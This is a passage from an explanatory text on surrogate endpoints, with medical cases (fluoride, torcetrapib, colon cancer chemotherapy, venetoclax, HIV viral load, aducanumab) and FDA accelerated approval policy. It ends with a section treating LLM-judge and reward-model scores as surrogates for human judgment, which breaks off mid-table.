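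Bone density failed as a surrogate for fractures because fluoride affected fracture risk in a new way, separate from its effect on density. Fluoride becomes part of the bone mineral and can make bone denser but more brittle, so a treated bone may be weaker than an untreated one of the same density. The drug also reduced density by 4 per cent in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone. A trial that measured only the spine would have missed this loss.

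Doctors could have suspected the problem, because people in parts of India with a lot of fluoride in the water developed dense but deformed and fragile bones. Biopsies of patients taking fluoride had also shown poorly mineralised bone. But only a trial could show whether a medical dose, taken with calcium, would do more good than harm.

Trials of other drugs later provided the trial-level evidence that bone density had lacked as a surrogate. In 2020 Dennis Black and colleagues combined 23 placebo-controlled trials with 91,779 participants. More than half of the trials tested bisphosphonates, which slow the breakdown of bone, and none tested fluoride. For changes in total hip density after two years, trial-level R² was 0.73 for spinal fractures but only 0.41 for hip fractures. The project has since grown to 52 randomised trials, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set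 to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*.

On 19 December, FDA (2025) accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months as a validated surrogate. Companies can use it instead of fractures as the main endpoint in late-stage trials of new treatments. The decision covers only post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture, not men or younger women.

The notice doesn't restrict the surrogate to drugs that work like those in the earlier trials. Black and colleagues had estimated that a difference of about 3.2 per cent in total hip density was enough to predict fewer hip fractures. Fluoride increased density in the neck of the thigh bone by 12 per cent, which suggests that it would easily have met that threshold. Identifying another drug like fluoride therefore requires evidence about bone quality. US regulators have long asked companies for animal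 studies of bone strength, partly because of the experience with fluoride.

### Cholesterol and torcetrapib

By the early 2000s, cholesterol had better support as a surrogate than bone density had when Riggs and colleagues began their trial. Statins lower low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the particles that carry cholesterol into artery walls. In 2005 an international collaboration combined 14 statin trials with about 90,000 participants and found that each reduction of 1 mmol/l (about 39 mg/dl) in LDL cholesterol came with about 21 per cent fewer major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, and about 12 per cent fewer deaths.

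Pfizer's drug torcetrapib also lowered LDL cholesterol, but its main attraction was that it greatly raised high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which carries cholesterol away from the arteries. The evidence for HDL as a surrogate was much weaker than for LDL. In American cohort studies, each extra mg/dl of HDL cholesterol was associated with a 2 to 3 per cent lower coronary risk, but these studies compared people with different HDL levels and did not test whether raising HDL with treatment reduced risk.

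The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk to torcetrapib or placebo. Everyone also took the statin atorvastatin. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25 per cent. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because of deaths among patients on the drug. In the final count, 93 people died on torcetrapib and 59 on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 1.58. The hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 1.25.

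Judging by the surrogates, the benefit should have been large. The drug lowered LDL cholesterol by roughly 20 mg/dl (0.5 mmol/l), from about 80 mg/dl. Based on the statin trials, that change alone would be expected to reduce vascular events by about 11 per cent. HDL cholesterol rose by about 35 mg/dl, which would have halved coronary disease if the association in the cohort studies were causal.

Like fluoride, torcetrapib also affected the outcome in ways the surrogate didn't capture. It raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The drug changes lipids by blocking a protein called CETP, but it also raised blood pressure in mice, which have no CETP, so this effect must come from some other action of the drug. The higher blood pressure probably doesn't explain all the harm. In trials of blood pressure drugs,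 a reduction of 5 mm Hg prevents about a tenth of major cardiovascular events. A similar rise would roughly cancel the expected benefit from lower LDL, leaving the 25 per cent increase unexplained.

Before ILLUMINATE, Pfizer knew from smaller trials that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but it did not know that the drug also raised aldosterone. A World Health Organization trial published in 1978 had already given reason for caution about cholesterol drugs in general. Clofibrate lowered cholesterol and prevented some heart attacks, but more men died on it than on placebo. Pfizer could therefore have foreseen that torcetrapib might do harm, though not that it would raise deaths by half.

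Trials of related drugs suggest that HDL would have been a poor surrogate even without the side effects. Dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about 30 per cent, barely changed LDL and didn't reduce cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib doubled HDL cholesterol and also lowered LDL. In a trial of 30,449 people, it reduced major coronary events by 9 per cent, about what its effect on LDL would predict. Evacetrapib fits the LDL explanation less well, since it lowered LDL cholesterol substantially but had no effect on events in about two years, though that may have been too short for the benefit to appear.

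### Disease-free survival in colon cancer

After surgeons remove a colon cancer, patients often have chemotherapy to prevent it from coming back. In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues tested disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. They used data on 20,898 patients in 18 trials of treatments based on fluorouracil, an older chemotherapy drug.

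Across the trials, hazard ratios for disease-free survival and overall survival had a correlation of 0.92, and the two endpoints led to the same conclusion in 23 of 25 comparisons. They agreed so closely because relapse usually came early and death soon followed. About 80 per cent of relapses occurred within three years, and 91 per cent of the patients who relapsed by then died within five years of starting the trial. Half of those who relapsed died within a year of the relapse.

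This last figure soon went out of date. New drugs and more frequent surgery for cancer that had spread to the liver roughly doubled how long patients lived after a relapse. If a treatment reduces relapses within three years from 30 to 24 per cent of patients, it reduces five-year deaths by 5.5 percentage points when 91 per cent of those who relapse die by the fifth year, but by only 3 points when half do. By the formula given earlier, a trial would need about 2,030 patients in each group to detect the smaller reduction, compared with 970 for the larger one.

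Treatment after relapse had changed, so the two settings were no longer comparable, even if the new drug did nothing unexpected. The surrogate still predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but it overstated the five-year benefit. In 2010, Aimery de Gramont and colleagues modelled longer survival after relapse and found that trials would need six or seven years of follow-up to show the effect on survival clearly. If doctors can cure a growing share of relapses, some of the difference might never appear.

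In a trial of 2,246 patients, adding oxaliplatin to fluorouracil raised three-year disease-free survival from 73 to 78 per cent, and US regulators approved oxaliplatin for this use in 2004 because of that result. Survival at six years was 78.5 per cent with oxaliplatin and 76.0 per cent without it. The surrogate had correctly predicted a benefit for a new drug, but the gain in survival was about half the gain in disease-free survival and took longer to appear. Doctors could have expected this smaller, later gain, since patients with advanced disease were already living longer.

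Bevacizumab was a harder test because it works differently from chemotherapy, by blocking the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. It had prolonged survival in patients whose colon cancer had spread. In the American C-08 trial, 2,672 patients received six months of chemotherapy after surgery, and half also received bevacizumab for a year.

During the first 15 months, bevacizumab appeared to work very well, with a hazard ratio for relapse or death of 0.61. After that the ratio was 1.22, as relapses in the bevacizumab group caught up. Over the whole trial the ratio was 0.89, which was not statistically significant, and the ratio for overall survival was 0.95. The drug seems to have delayed relapses while patients were taking it, but not prevented them.

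A larger international trial, AVANT, produced a worse result. Among patients with cancer in the lymph nodes, adding bevacizumab to the standard chemotherapy gave hazard ratios of 1.17 for disease-free survival and 1.27 for death. The 95 per cent confidence interval for death ran from 1.03 to 1.57, so bevacizumab may have shortened lives.

In these trials, the length of follow-up mattered more than the choice of endpoint. Sargent and colleagues had validated disease-free survival at three years, and the three-year results correctly gave no reason to expect a survival benefit from bevacizumab. Disease-free survival at one year would have been badly misleading. With fluorouracil, an early reduction in relapses usually lasted, but investigators had grounds to doubt that this would hold for a drug that restrains tumours instead of killing them. They could guard against this error by following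 patients well beyond the end of treatment, as both trials did.

### Venetoclax in myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the cells in bone marrow that make antibodies. Doctors judge treatment by how far the cancer shrinks, how long it stays under control and whether sensitive tests still find cancer cells in the marrow that routine tests miss, called minimal residual disease. Patients without detectable residual disease do better in the long run, and US regulators had approved several myeloma drugs based on response rates.

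Venetoclax kills cancer cells by blocking BCL-2, a protein that helps them survive. The BELLINI trial enrolled 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment. It randomly assigned two thirds to venetoclax and one third to a placebo, and all the patients also took the standard drugs bortezomib and dexamethasone. The table combines an FDA analysis (2019) with the count of fatal infections from The ASCO Post's *Addition of Venetoclax to Bortezomib/Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma*, which summarizes the trial's first publication.

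| | Venetoclax (194 patients) | Placebo (97 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer shrank at least partially | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| No detectable residual disease | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Median progression-free survival | 22.4 months | 11.5 months |
| Severe side effects | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Serious infections | 28.0% | 27.1% |
| Fatal infections | 8 | 0 |
| Deaths from any cause | 41 (21.1%) | 11 (11.3%) |

Venetoclax improved every measure of the cancer, yet the hazard ratio for death was 2.03 (95 per cent interval 1.04 to 3.94). Progression-free survival counts a death and a regrowth of the cancer equally, so it improved because venetoclax delayed enough regrowths to outweigh the additional deaths.

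The new path from treatment to death was mainly infection. The ASCO Post reports that 13 patients on venetoclax and one on placebo died within 30 days of their last dose, and eight of those 13 deaths involved an infection. The usual comparison of serious infection rates would not have revealed the danger, because the rates were about the same in both groups. But patients on venetoclax were more likely to die of their infections.

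In March 2019 the FDA stopped enrolment in the other myeloma trials of venetoclax. Patients who were benefiting could continue if they gave consent again. The warning didn't apply to the drug's approved uses in other diseases, for which the FDA still considered it safe and effective.

The excess of deaths looked smaller with longer follow-up. In *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone*, Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2025) reported a hazard ratio for death of 1.19 after a median of almost four years, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.77, so it is uncertain whether venetoclax shortened survival over the whole period. The drug had roughly doubled progression-free survival, but there was still no sign that patients lived longer as a result. Kumar and colleagues advise against using it in the general population of patients with relapsed myeloma.

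The average also hid large differences between patients. Some people with myeloma have t(11;14), an exchange of pieces between chromosomes 11 and 14, and their cancer cells tend to depend on BCL-2. *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients* reports that these patients had a median progression-free survival of 36.8 months with venetoclax and 9.3 months with placebo. The deaths on venetoclax occurred mostly in patients without t(11;14) and with low BCL-2 levels. But only 35 patients in the trial had t(11;14), and the interval for their hazard ratio for death runs from 0.16 to 2.32, so the trial can't show that venetoclax helps them live longer.

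Investigators could have predicted who would respond. *Updates in the Use of BCL-2-Family Small Molecule Inhibitors* describes an earlier trial of venetoclax alone in 66 patients. The cancer shrank in 12 of the 30 patients with t(11;14), but in only 2 of the 36 others. But a small trial of venetoclax with bortezomib and dexamethasone had found a 90 per cent response rate in patients whose cancer did not resist bortezomib, which seemed to justify enrolling a broader group. That trial had no control group, so it couldn't show how much venetoclax had contributed, or that fatal infections would be more common with venetoclax than without it.

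### Residual disease as an endpoint after BELLINI

Surrogates stayed in use in myeloma after BELLINI. Newer treatments shrink the cancer in more than 60 to 70 per cent of relapsed patients and 90 per cent of newly diagnosed ones, so comparing two good drugs by response rate would take an impractically large trial. In April 2024 the US regulator's cancer advisers voted 12 to 0 that residual disease was an acceptable endpoint for accelerated approval, which lets a drug be sold before its benefit is confirmed.

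FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), a draft guidance published in January, adopts this position. A patient counts as a success if routine tests show a complete response and a more sensitive test finds no more than one cancer cell in 100,000. FDA prefers randomised trials and asks companies to keep following patients for progression and survival. It also recommends tracking deaths to assess safety, even when survival is not a main endpoint.

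The draft states explicitly that there isn't enough evidence to use residual disease as a surrogate in trials of maintenance treatment, in smouldering myeloma (an early form without symptoms) or in myeloma that has spread outside the bone marrow. The analyses the advisers considered also left out trials of CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's own modified immune cells, so the regulator regards the surrogate's value for that treatment as unknown.

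Relapsed myeloma falls within these limits, although the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy* (Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials with 15,304 patients. Treatments with larger effects on residual disease also had larger effects on progression-free survival, and this relation was clear in newly diagnosed patients. In relapsed patients, the estimated slope relating the two effects was about a sixth as steep and could have been due to chance (P = 0.635).

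A different analysis, described in *Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma*, found a trial-level R² of 0.70 with progression-free survival across 15 trials. The association also held in relapsed patients, but only six of the trials were in that group. CGTLive (2024) reports that the regulator's statistician told the advisers that trial-level associations were generally weaker for overall survival than for progression-free survival.

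The first major use of the new endpoint was in relapsed patients. On 13 August, FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval to iberdomide, combined with daratumumab and dexamethasone, for adults who had had at least one course of treatment. The manufacturer, quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Bristol Myers Squibb’s Zenbexus for Multiple Myeloma*, said it was the first approval in relapsed myeloma based on residual disease. The control group received bortezomib instead of iberdomide. Among the first 420 patients randomised, 41 per cent of the iberdomide group and 21 per cent of the control group had a complete response with no detectable residual disease.

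Shah, Miandad and colleagues (2026), in *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*, point out that the comparison somewhat favoured iberdomide. A clear test at any time counted as a success, and patients took iberdomide until their cancer progressed, while the control group stopped bortezomib after eight cycles. The iberdomide group therefore had longer to reach a deep response. Shah and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, but they stress that nobody has yet shown that the drug prolongs survival.

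Venetoclax would probably have met the same endpoint, since residual disease was undetectable in 13 per cent of patients on the drug and 1 per cent on placebo. The recommended check on deaths offers some protection, but it may come too early to be reliable. In BELLINI, after almost 18 months, nearly four times as many patients had died on venetoclax as on placebo, in a group twice the size. The difference had a P value of 0.034, but the trial's rules for stopping early required 0.004.

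## When an imperfect surrogate is good enough to act on

Regulators approve drugs every year on surrogates that would fail many of the tests described so far. One argument for this is that while investigators wait for enough deaths to finish a trial, patients outside it die without a drug that might have saved them. Some surrogates predict the true endpoint well enough to make early approval worth the risk. If the approval was a mistake, a later trial can reveal it and the regulator can take the drug off the market. Regulators hardly need that trial when the surrogate is excellent, but they rely on it more as the surrogate gets weaker, and almost entirely when it is poor.

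### What waiting costs

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated what patients would have lost by waiting for cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on surrogates, for 90 uses between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, took one of these drugs during early access. By the end of 2022, they had gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months each, compared with the treatments they would otherwise have had.

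Most of them gained much less than that, because three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer account for 68 per cent of the total. The estimated gain was zero for 41 of the 90 uses and negative for four. Some of the zeros are assumptions, since Naci and colleagues counted no gain where a drug had no survival data. When insurance records didn't show which of several similar uses a patient's drug was for, they assigned it to the use with a survival benefit, which favours early approval. Delaying approval would have led to the loss of many lives for a few drugs, but there is no evidence that it would have led to the loss of any for about half of them.

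### How FDA grades surrogates

FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* sorts surrogates by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate has a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit, so a company can use it to win ordinary approval. Blood pressure is a validated surrogate for stroke because many different drugs have lowered both blood pressure and the risk of stroke. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to count as validated, so it can support only accelerated approval. Researchers are still evaluating candidate surrogates, which can't support either kind of approval.

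FDA sets no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely". *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance, calls it a matter of judgment. The best support is trial-level association in trials of other treatments. Rare diseases seldom have enough trials to show this, so FDA also considers animal studies, epidemiology and knowledge of how the disease works.

The size of the effect on S matters too. Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, makes the body produce a shortened form of dystrophin, a muscle protein that patients lack. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10 per cent of the normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely. It stayed below 1 per cent in the trials, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016.

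One of the draft's examples shows how uncertain these judgments are. FDA lists a rise in haemoglobin as reasonably likely to predict that people with sickle cell disease will feel or function better. It approved voxelotor on that basis, but Pfizer withdrew the drug a few months before the draft appeared because of an excess of deaths and painful crises in later data.

### Accelerated approval and the rules in 2026

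FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic. It covers drugs that treat serious conditions and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must show that the drug changes S, with evidence that meets the same legal standard as for ordinary approval. FDA accepts more uncertainty only about whether the change in S will improve T.

The company must then run a confirmatory trial, which usually measures T directly. If the trial verifies the benefit, FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails, if the company doesn't conduct it diligently, if other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company promotes it misleadingly.

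Congress tightened these rules in late 2022. FDA must now set conditions for the confirmatory trial by the date of approval, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. It can also require the trial to be under way before approval. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

In draft guidance on these powers, FDA says it will normally refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial has a realistic completion date, has started enrolling patients and is making progress. Anbil (2026), in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*, adds that FDA may sometimes require full enrolment first, and that its main guidance was still not final in May. In 2026, companies must therefore comply with the law but not with the drafts.

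FDA also allows exceptions. In September 2025 it approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the US, without requiring the company to begin enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial until early 2026. However, in a more general draft guidance from June 2026, FDA now describes clinical endpoints as "preferred when feasible" and surrogates as an alternative, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

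### Viral load and CD4 counts in HIV

The strongest case for acting on a surrogate comes from HIV, although the first surrogate researchers tried there, the CD4 count, was weak. People with low CD4 counts develop AIDS sooner, so the count predicts prognosis well, but Buyse and Molenberghs cite research from the early 1990s that found it "only of limited value" as a surrogate.

The Concorde trial, published in 1994, randomly assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to start zidovudine immediately or wait until they became ill. Within three months, CD4 counts were about 30 cells per microlitre higher in the immediate group, and the difference persisted. But after three years, 18 per cent of each group had developed AIDS or died, and survival was 92 per cent with immediate treatment and 94 per cent with deferred treatment.

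Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is closer to the cause of the disease than the CD4 count is. In a cohort of 1,604 men that John Mellors and colleagues described in 1997, 5 per cent of those with the lowest viral loads developed AIDS within six years, compared with 80 per cent of those with the highest. Like the evidence for CD4 counts, this linked the marker to patients' outcomes, but trials soon provided evidence about treatment effects. In March 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to indinavir, a drug from a new class, based on its effects on viral load and CD4 counts. Early in 1997 investigators stopped a trial of 1,156 patients because adding indinavir to two older drugs had reduced the proportion who developed AIDS or died from 11 to 6 per cent. Accelerated approval had given patients access to an effective drug almost a year before a trial confirmed that it prolonged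 life.

The FDA later accepted lasting suppression of HIV as grounds for ordinary approval, after pooled trial data showed that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load were associated with less disease progression. But in 2000 the HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group combined 16 trials of older drugs and found that short-term changes in viral load and CD4 count were both imperfect surrogates, because treatments with similar effects on the markers could differ in their effects on AIDS and death. Keeping the virus undetectable for a year is a stricter standard than a small fall in viral load over a few months.

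Two trials published in 2009 more clearly separated the effect of raising CD4 counts from that of suppressing HIV. They tested adding interleukin-2, a protein that stimulates immune cells and raises CD4 counts without suppressing HIV, to standard HIV drugs. The trials included 4,111 and 1,695 patients, and CD4 counts averaged 160 and 59 cells higher, respectively, than in the control groups. After about seven years, the hazard ratios for serious AIDS-related illness or death were 0.94 and 0.91, with confidence intervals that included no effect. A higher CD4 count is a good sign when a drug raises it by suppressing the virus, but raising it directly brought no clear benefit in these trials.

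### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, because it removed amyloid from patients' brains. Unusually, Biogen had already measured the true endpoint, T, in two trials of identical design, each with about 1,640 patients. It stopped both in 2019 when an interim analysis suggested they would fail.

The final results of the two trials conflicted. In one, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, a statistically significant difference. In the other, they declined by 0.03 points more. The drug greatly reduced amyloid in both trials. It also caused brain swelling in about a third of patients on the high dose, usually without symptoms.

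When FDA asked its 11 advisers whether they could accept the successful trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, ten voted no and one was uncertain. FDA then used accelerated approval instead, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency argued that amyloid reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and pointed out that larger reductions were associated with slower decline across several amyloid drugs. Supporters also noted that fewer patients in the failed trial had received the full dose for long enough, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

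A surrogate is useful when nobody yet knows the effect on T. Here, two trials with about 3,300 patients had already provided evidence on T, and the same effect on S had come with a small benefit in one trial and none in the other. Apart from any doubts about amyloid, the objection to the approval is that relying on S gave less weight to the better evidence.

Later trials have strengthened the case for amyloid as a surrogate. Lecanemab, another drug that removes it, slowed decline by 0.45 points over 18 months in a trial of 1,795 patients. But gantenerumab also removed a large amount of amyloid and had no significant benefit in two trials. Lecanemab's success doesn't show that aducanumab works, and a confirmatory trial will probably never determine whether it does. FDA had given Biogen until about 2030 to finish one, but the company abandoned the drug in 2024.

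### How often later trials found a benefit

Most studies of how accelerated approvals have turned out concern cancer drugs, which received more than 80 per cent of these approvals between 2010 and 2020. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 129 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023. HealthDay's *AACR* (2024) reports that 46 of them had more than five years of follow-up, and that FDA had converted 63 per cent of these to ordinary approval. Only 20 of the 46 (43 per cent) had shown longer survival or better quality of life. OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes that seven drugs still had trials running. Excluding them, the proportion is 20 of 39, or about half.

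Naci and colleagues looked only at survival, with about four years or more of follow-up. Of their 90 approvals, 27 had shown a survival benefit, 30 had not, and the effect on survival was unknown for 33. Over a longer period, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a survival benefit in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials of drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Only 35 of the trials reported quality of life, which improved in 14.

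The true share of drugs that prolong life may be higher. Small trials can miss a real benefit, and some trials let control patients switch to the new drug when their cancer grew, which makes the groups' survival more alike. These problems could hide a benefit, but they aren't evidence of one.

This record also covers only some uses of surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study that found that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were ordinary approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates. Accelerated approval at least requires the company to run another trial.

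### Late trials and surrogates that confirm surrogates

Critics reply that the promised confirmatory trials often run late or never test the effect on T. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of 38 drugs with accelerated approval, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main endpoint. In Naci and colleagues' study, only 25 of the 51 accelerated approvals that FDA converted to regular approval had evidence of longer survival.

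One surrogate can sometimes usefully confirm another. The FDA could reasonably approve HIV drugs based on an early fall in viral load and confirm the benefit with lasting suppression, because other trials had connected suppression with survival. This approach is much weaker when the first trial measures tumour shrinkage and the next measures progression-free survival, since effects on neither reliably predict effects on overall survival.

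Even a failed trial doesn't guarantee that a drug will be withdrawn quickly, or at all. Makena, a hormone injection, received accelerated approval in 2011 because it appeared to reduce preterm births, a surrogate for harm to the baby. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found no reduction in preterm births or in serious complications among newborns. FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the process took 30 months. In 2024 FDA converted the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, from accelerated to full for patients who could walk, although its confirmatory trial had missed its main endpoint.

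The withdrawal process shows signs of improvement. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. Under the new procedure, the myeloma drug Pepaxto left the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it.

### Comparing approval now with waiting

A simple calculation shows how much these delays matter. Suppose 1,000 patients a year could take a new drug, and a trial that measures deaths will take four years. Because the surrogate is weak, the drug has a 30 per cent chance of preventing 50 deaths per 1,000 patients, a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing, and a 20 per cent chance of causing 25 extra deaths per 1,000. The 30 per cent matches the share of approvals with a proven survival benefit in Naci and colleagues' study, and the other figures are invented.

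If the drug works, approving it now helps patients only during the four years of the trial, because after that they would get it anyway. The expected benefit is 0.30 × 50 × 4, or 60 deaths prevented. If the drug is harmful, it does damage until it is withdrawn. If that also takes four years, the expected harm is 0.20 × 25 × 4, or 20 deaths. Approving now therefore saves 40 lives on average, even though the drug is probably useless or harmful.

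| Years a harmful drug stays on the market | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 12 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 16 | 60 | 80 | −20 |

Makena was on the market for 12 years. Such slow withdrawal matters much less with a better surrogate. If a drug had a 60 per cent chance of working and a 5 per cent chance of doing harm, approving it now would become the worse choice only if a harmful drug stayed on the market for 96 years.

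More severe harm leaves less time to correct a mistake. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, encainide and flecainide caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Replacing 25 with 48 and keeping the original probabilities reduces the break-even point from 12 years to just over six.

The result also changes if patients already have a good treatment. Suppose an existing drug prevents 40 deaths per 1,000 patients, and patients stop taking it when they start the new one. Switching then leads to 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 if the new drug works, but 40 more if it does nothing and 65 more if it is harmful. On average, switching leads to 30 more deaths per 1,000, so regulators should wait. This is a good reason to restrict accelerated approval to drugs that offer something existing treatments don't.

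The calculation leaves out money. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, which is above the usual US ceiling for good value of $100,000 to $150,000. Only a third of the money went to drugs with a proven survival benefit. If the rest could have paid for treatments known to work, spending it on ineffective drugs led to some deaths, even when the drugs themselves were harmless.

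## Scores given by AI models as surrogates for human judgment

Developers of AI systems also rely on surrogates. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its customer service chatbot is better than the old one. It could pay experts to read thousands of answers, or release both versions and see which solves more customers' problems. Both methods take time and money, so many developers have another AI model score the answers instead.

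A large language model that scores answers is called an LLM judge. The developer gives it the question, the answer and written instructions, and it returns a grade, a pass or fail verdict, or a choice between two answers. Developers also use LLM judges to moderate content, check commercial systems and help train reward models, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026).

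A reward model learns to predict human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual version,

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 50 per cent if their scores are equal and 73 per cent if A scores one point higher. Developers then train another model to produce higher-scoring answers, or choose the highest-scoring of several answers.

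In the notation used so far, Z is the version of the AI system, with 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. S is the score from the judge or reward model. T is the human judgment that the score replaces, or an outcome such as whether the customer's problem was solved. Prompts take the place of patients, and comparison is easier than in medicine because a developer can give the same prompt to both versions, whereas no patient can both take a drug and not take it.

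### A score that measures the answer

Blood pressure is part of the process that leads to a stroke, but a judge's score isn't part of any process that helps the customer, who never sees it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) treat the score and the human outcome as two measurements of the same answer. Training a model on the score can change which answers people receive, but changing the score of a given answer doesn't make the answer better. Asking how much of the effect on T passes through S therefore makes little sense.

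The fourth criterion, f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), becomes a claim about measurement. It requires answers with the same score to be equally good whichever version wrote them. For a measurement, the more natural condition is the reverse:

f(S | T, Z) = f(S | T).

This means the judge tends to give equally good answers the same scores, whichever version wrote them.

If one version is better than the other, both conditions can hold only if the judge is perfect. Suppose that 63 per cent of the old version's answers are good and 65 per cent of the new version's. For both versions, the judge passes 90 per cent of good answers and rejects 95 per cent of bad ones. Among the answers it rejects, 15.2 per cent of the old version's and 16.4 per cent of the new version's are actually good. The fourth criterion is not met, but only because the new version writes more good answers, so the judge rejects more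 of them by mistake. This matters little here, because the judge's pass rate still rises by 1.7 points when the true gain is 2.0.

### Four claims about a judge

People can mean several things when they say that a judge is valid. Schultzberg distinguishes four claims.

| Claim | What has to match | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on single outputs | The judge's and a person's verdict on the same answer | Human labels for a sample of answers |
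| Ranking of systems | The order in which the judge and people place several systems | Scores and human preferences for each system |
| User-level surrogacy | A user's outcome and the score, as in Prentice's fourth criterion | S and T for the same users |
| Prediction of effects across changes | A change's effect on the score and its effect on the outcome | Many past changes with both effects measured |

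A company that wants to release a new version because of its scores needs evidence that a change's effect on the scores predicts its effect on customer outcomes. Validation studies usually test whether the scores agree with human judgment on single outputs or rank systems in the same order. User-level surrogacy is hard to check because the scores come from test prompts and the outcomes from customers, so nobody has both for the same person. Even if it were shown, it wouldn't be enough to justify the release, since individual-level and trial-level association can each exist without the other.

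*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models agree with human experts when grading single outputs. Fifty-four models graded 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three human experts also graded each answer. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average grade, and 27 of those agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, or more closely.

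The study used kappa as well as correlation because consistent harshness does not lower correlation. In its example, an AI judge that always grades 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 with human grades but a kappa of only 0.45.

Many models can grade answers against a reference about as well as a person can. But average agreement across all answers doesn't show that a judge is equally accurate on each system. Ranking whole systems correctly doesn't show that it is equally accurate on the versions before and after a small change, either. Schultzberg treats such rankings as an extreme case of pooling different classes of treatment, because the gaps between models are far larger than the effect of a typical product change.

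### When the judge is less accurate on one version

The effect of a judge's errors depends on its sensitivity (Se), the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity (Sp), the share of bad answers it fails. If a share p of a version's answers are good, then

judge's pass rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

If Se and Sp are the same for both versions, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

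apparent effect = (Se + Sp − 1) × true effect.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85, so a gain of 2.0 points appeared as 1.7. A developer who knows the multiplier can divide the measured gain by it to estimate the true gain.

Now suppose the judge's sensitivity is only 0.87 for the new version, perhaps because the judge tends to mark down that version's writing style.

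| | Old version | New version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 56.70% | 56.55% | −0.15 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 1.85% | 1.75% | −0.10 |
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |

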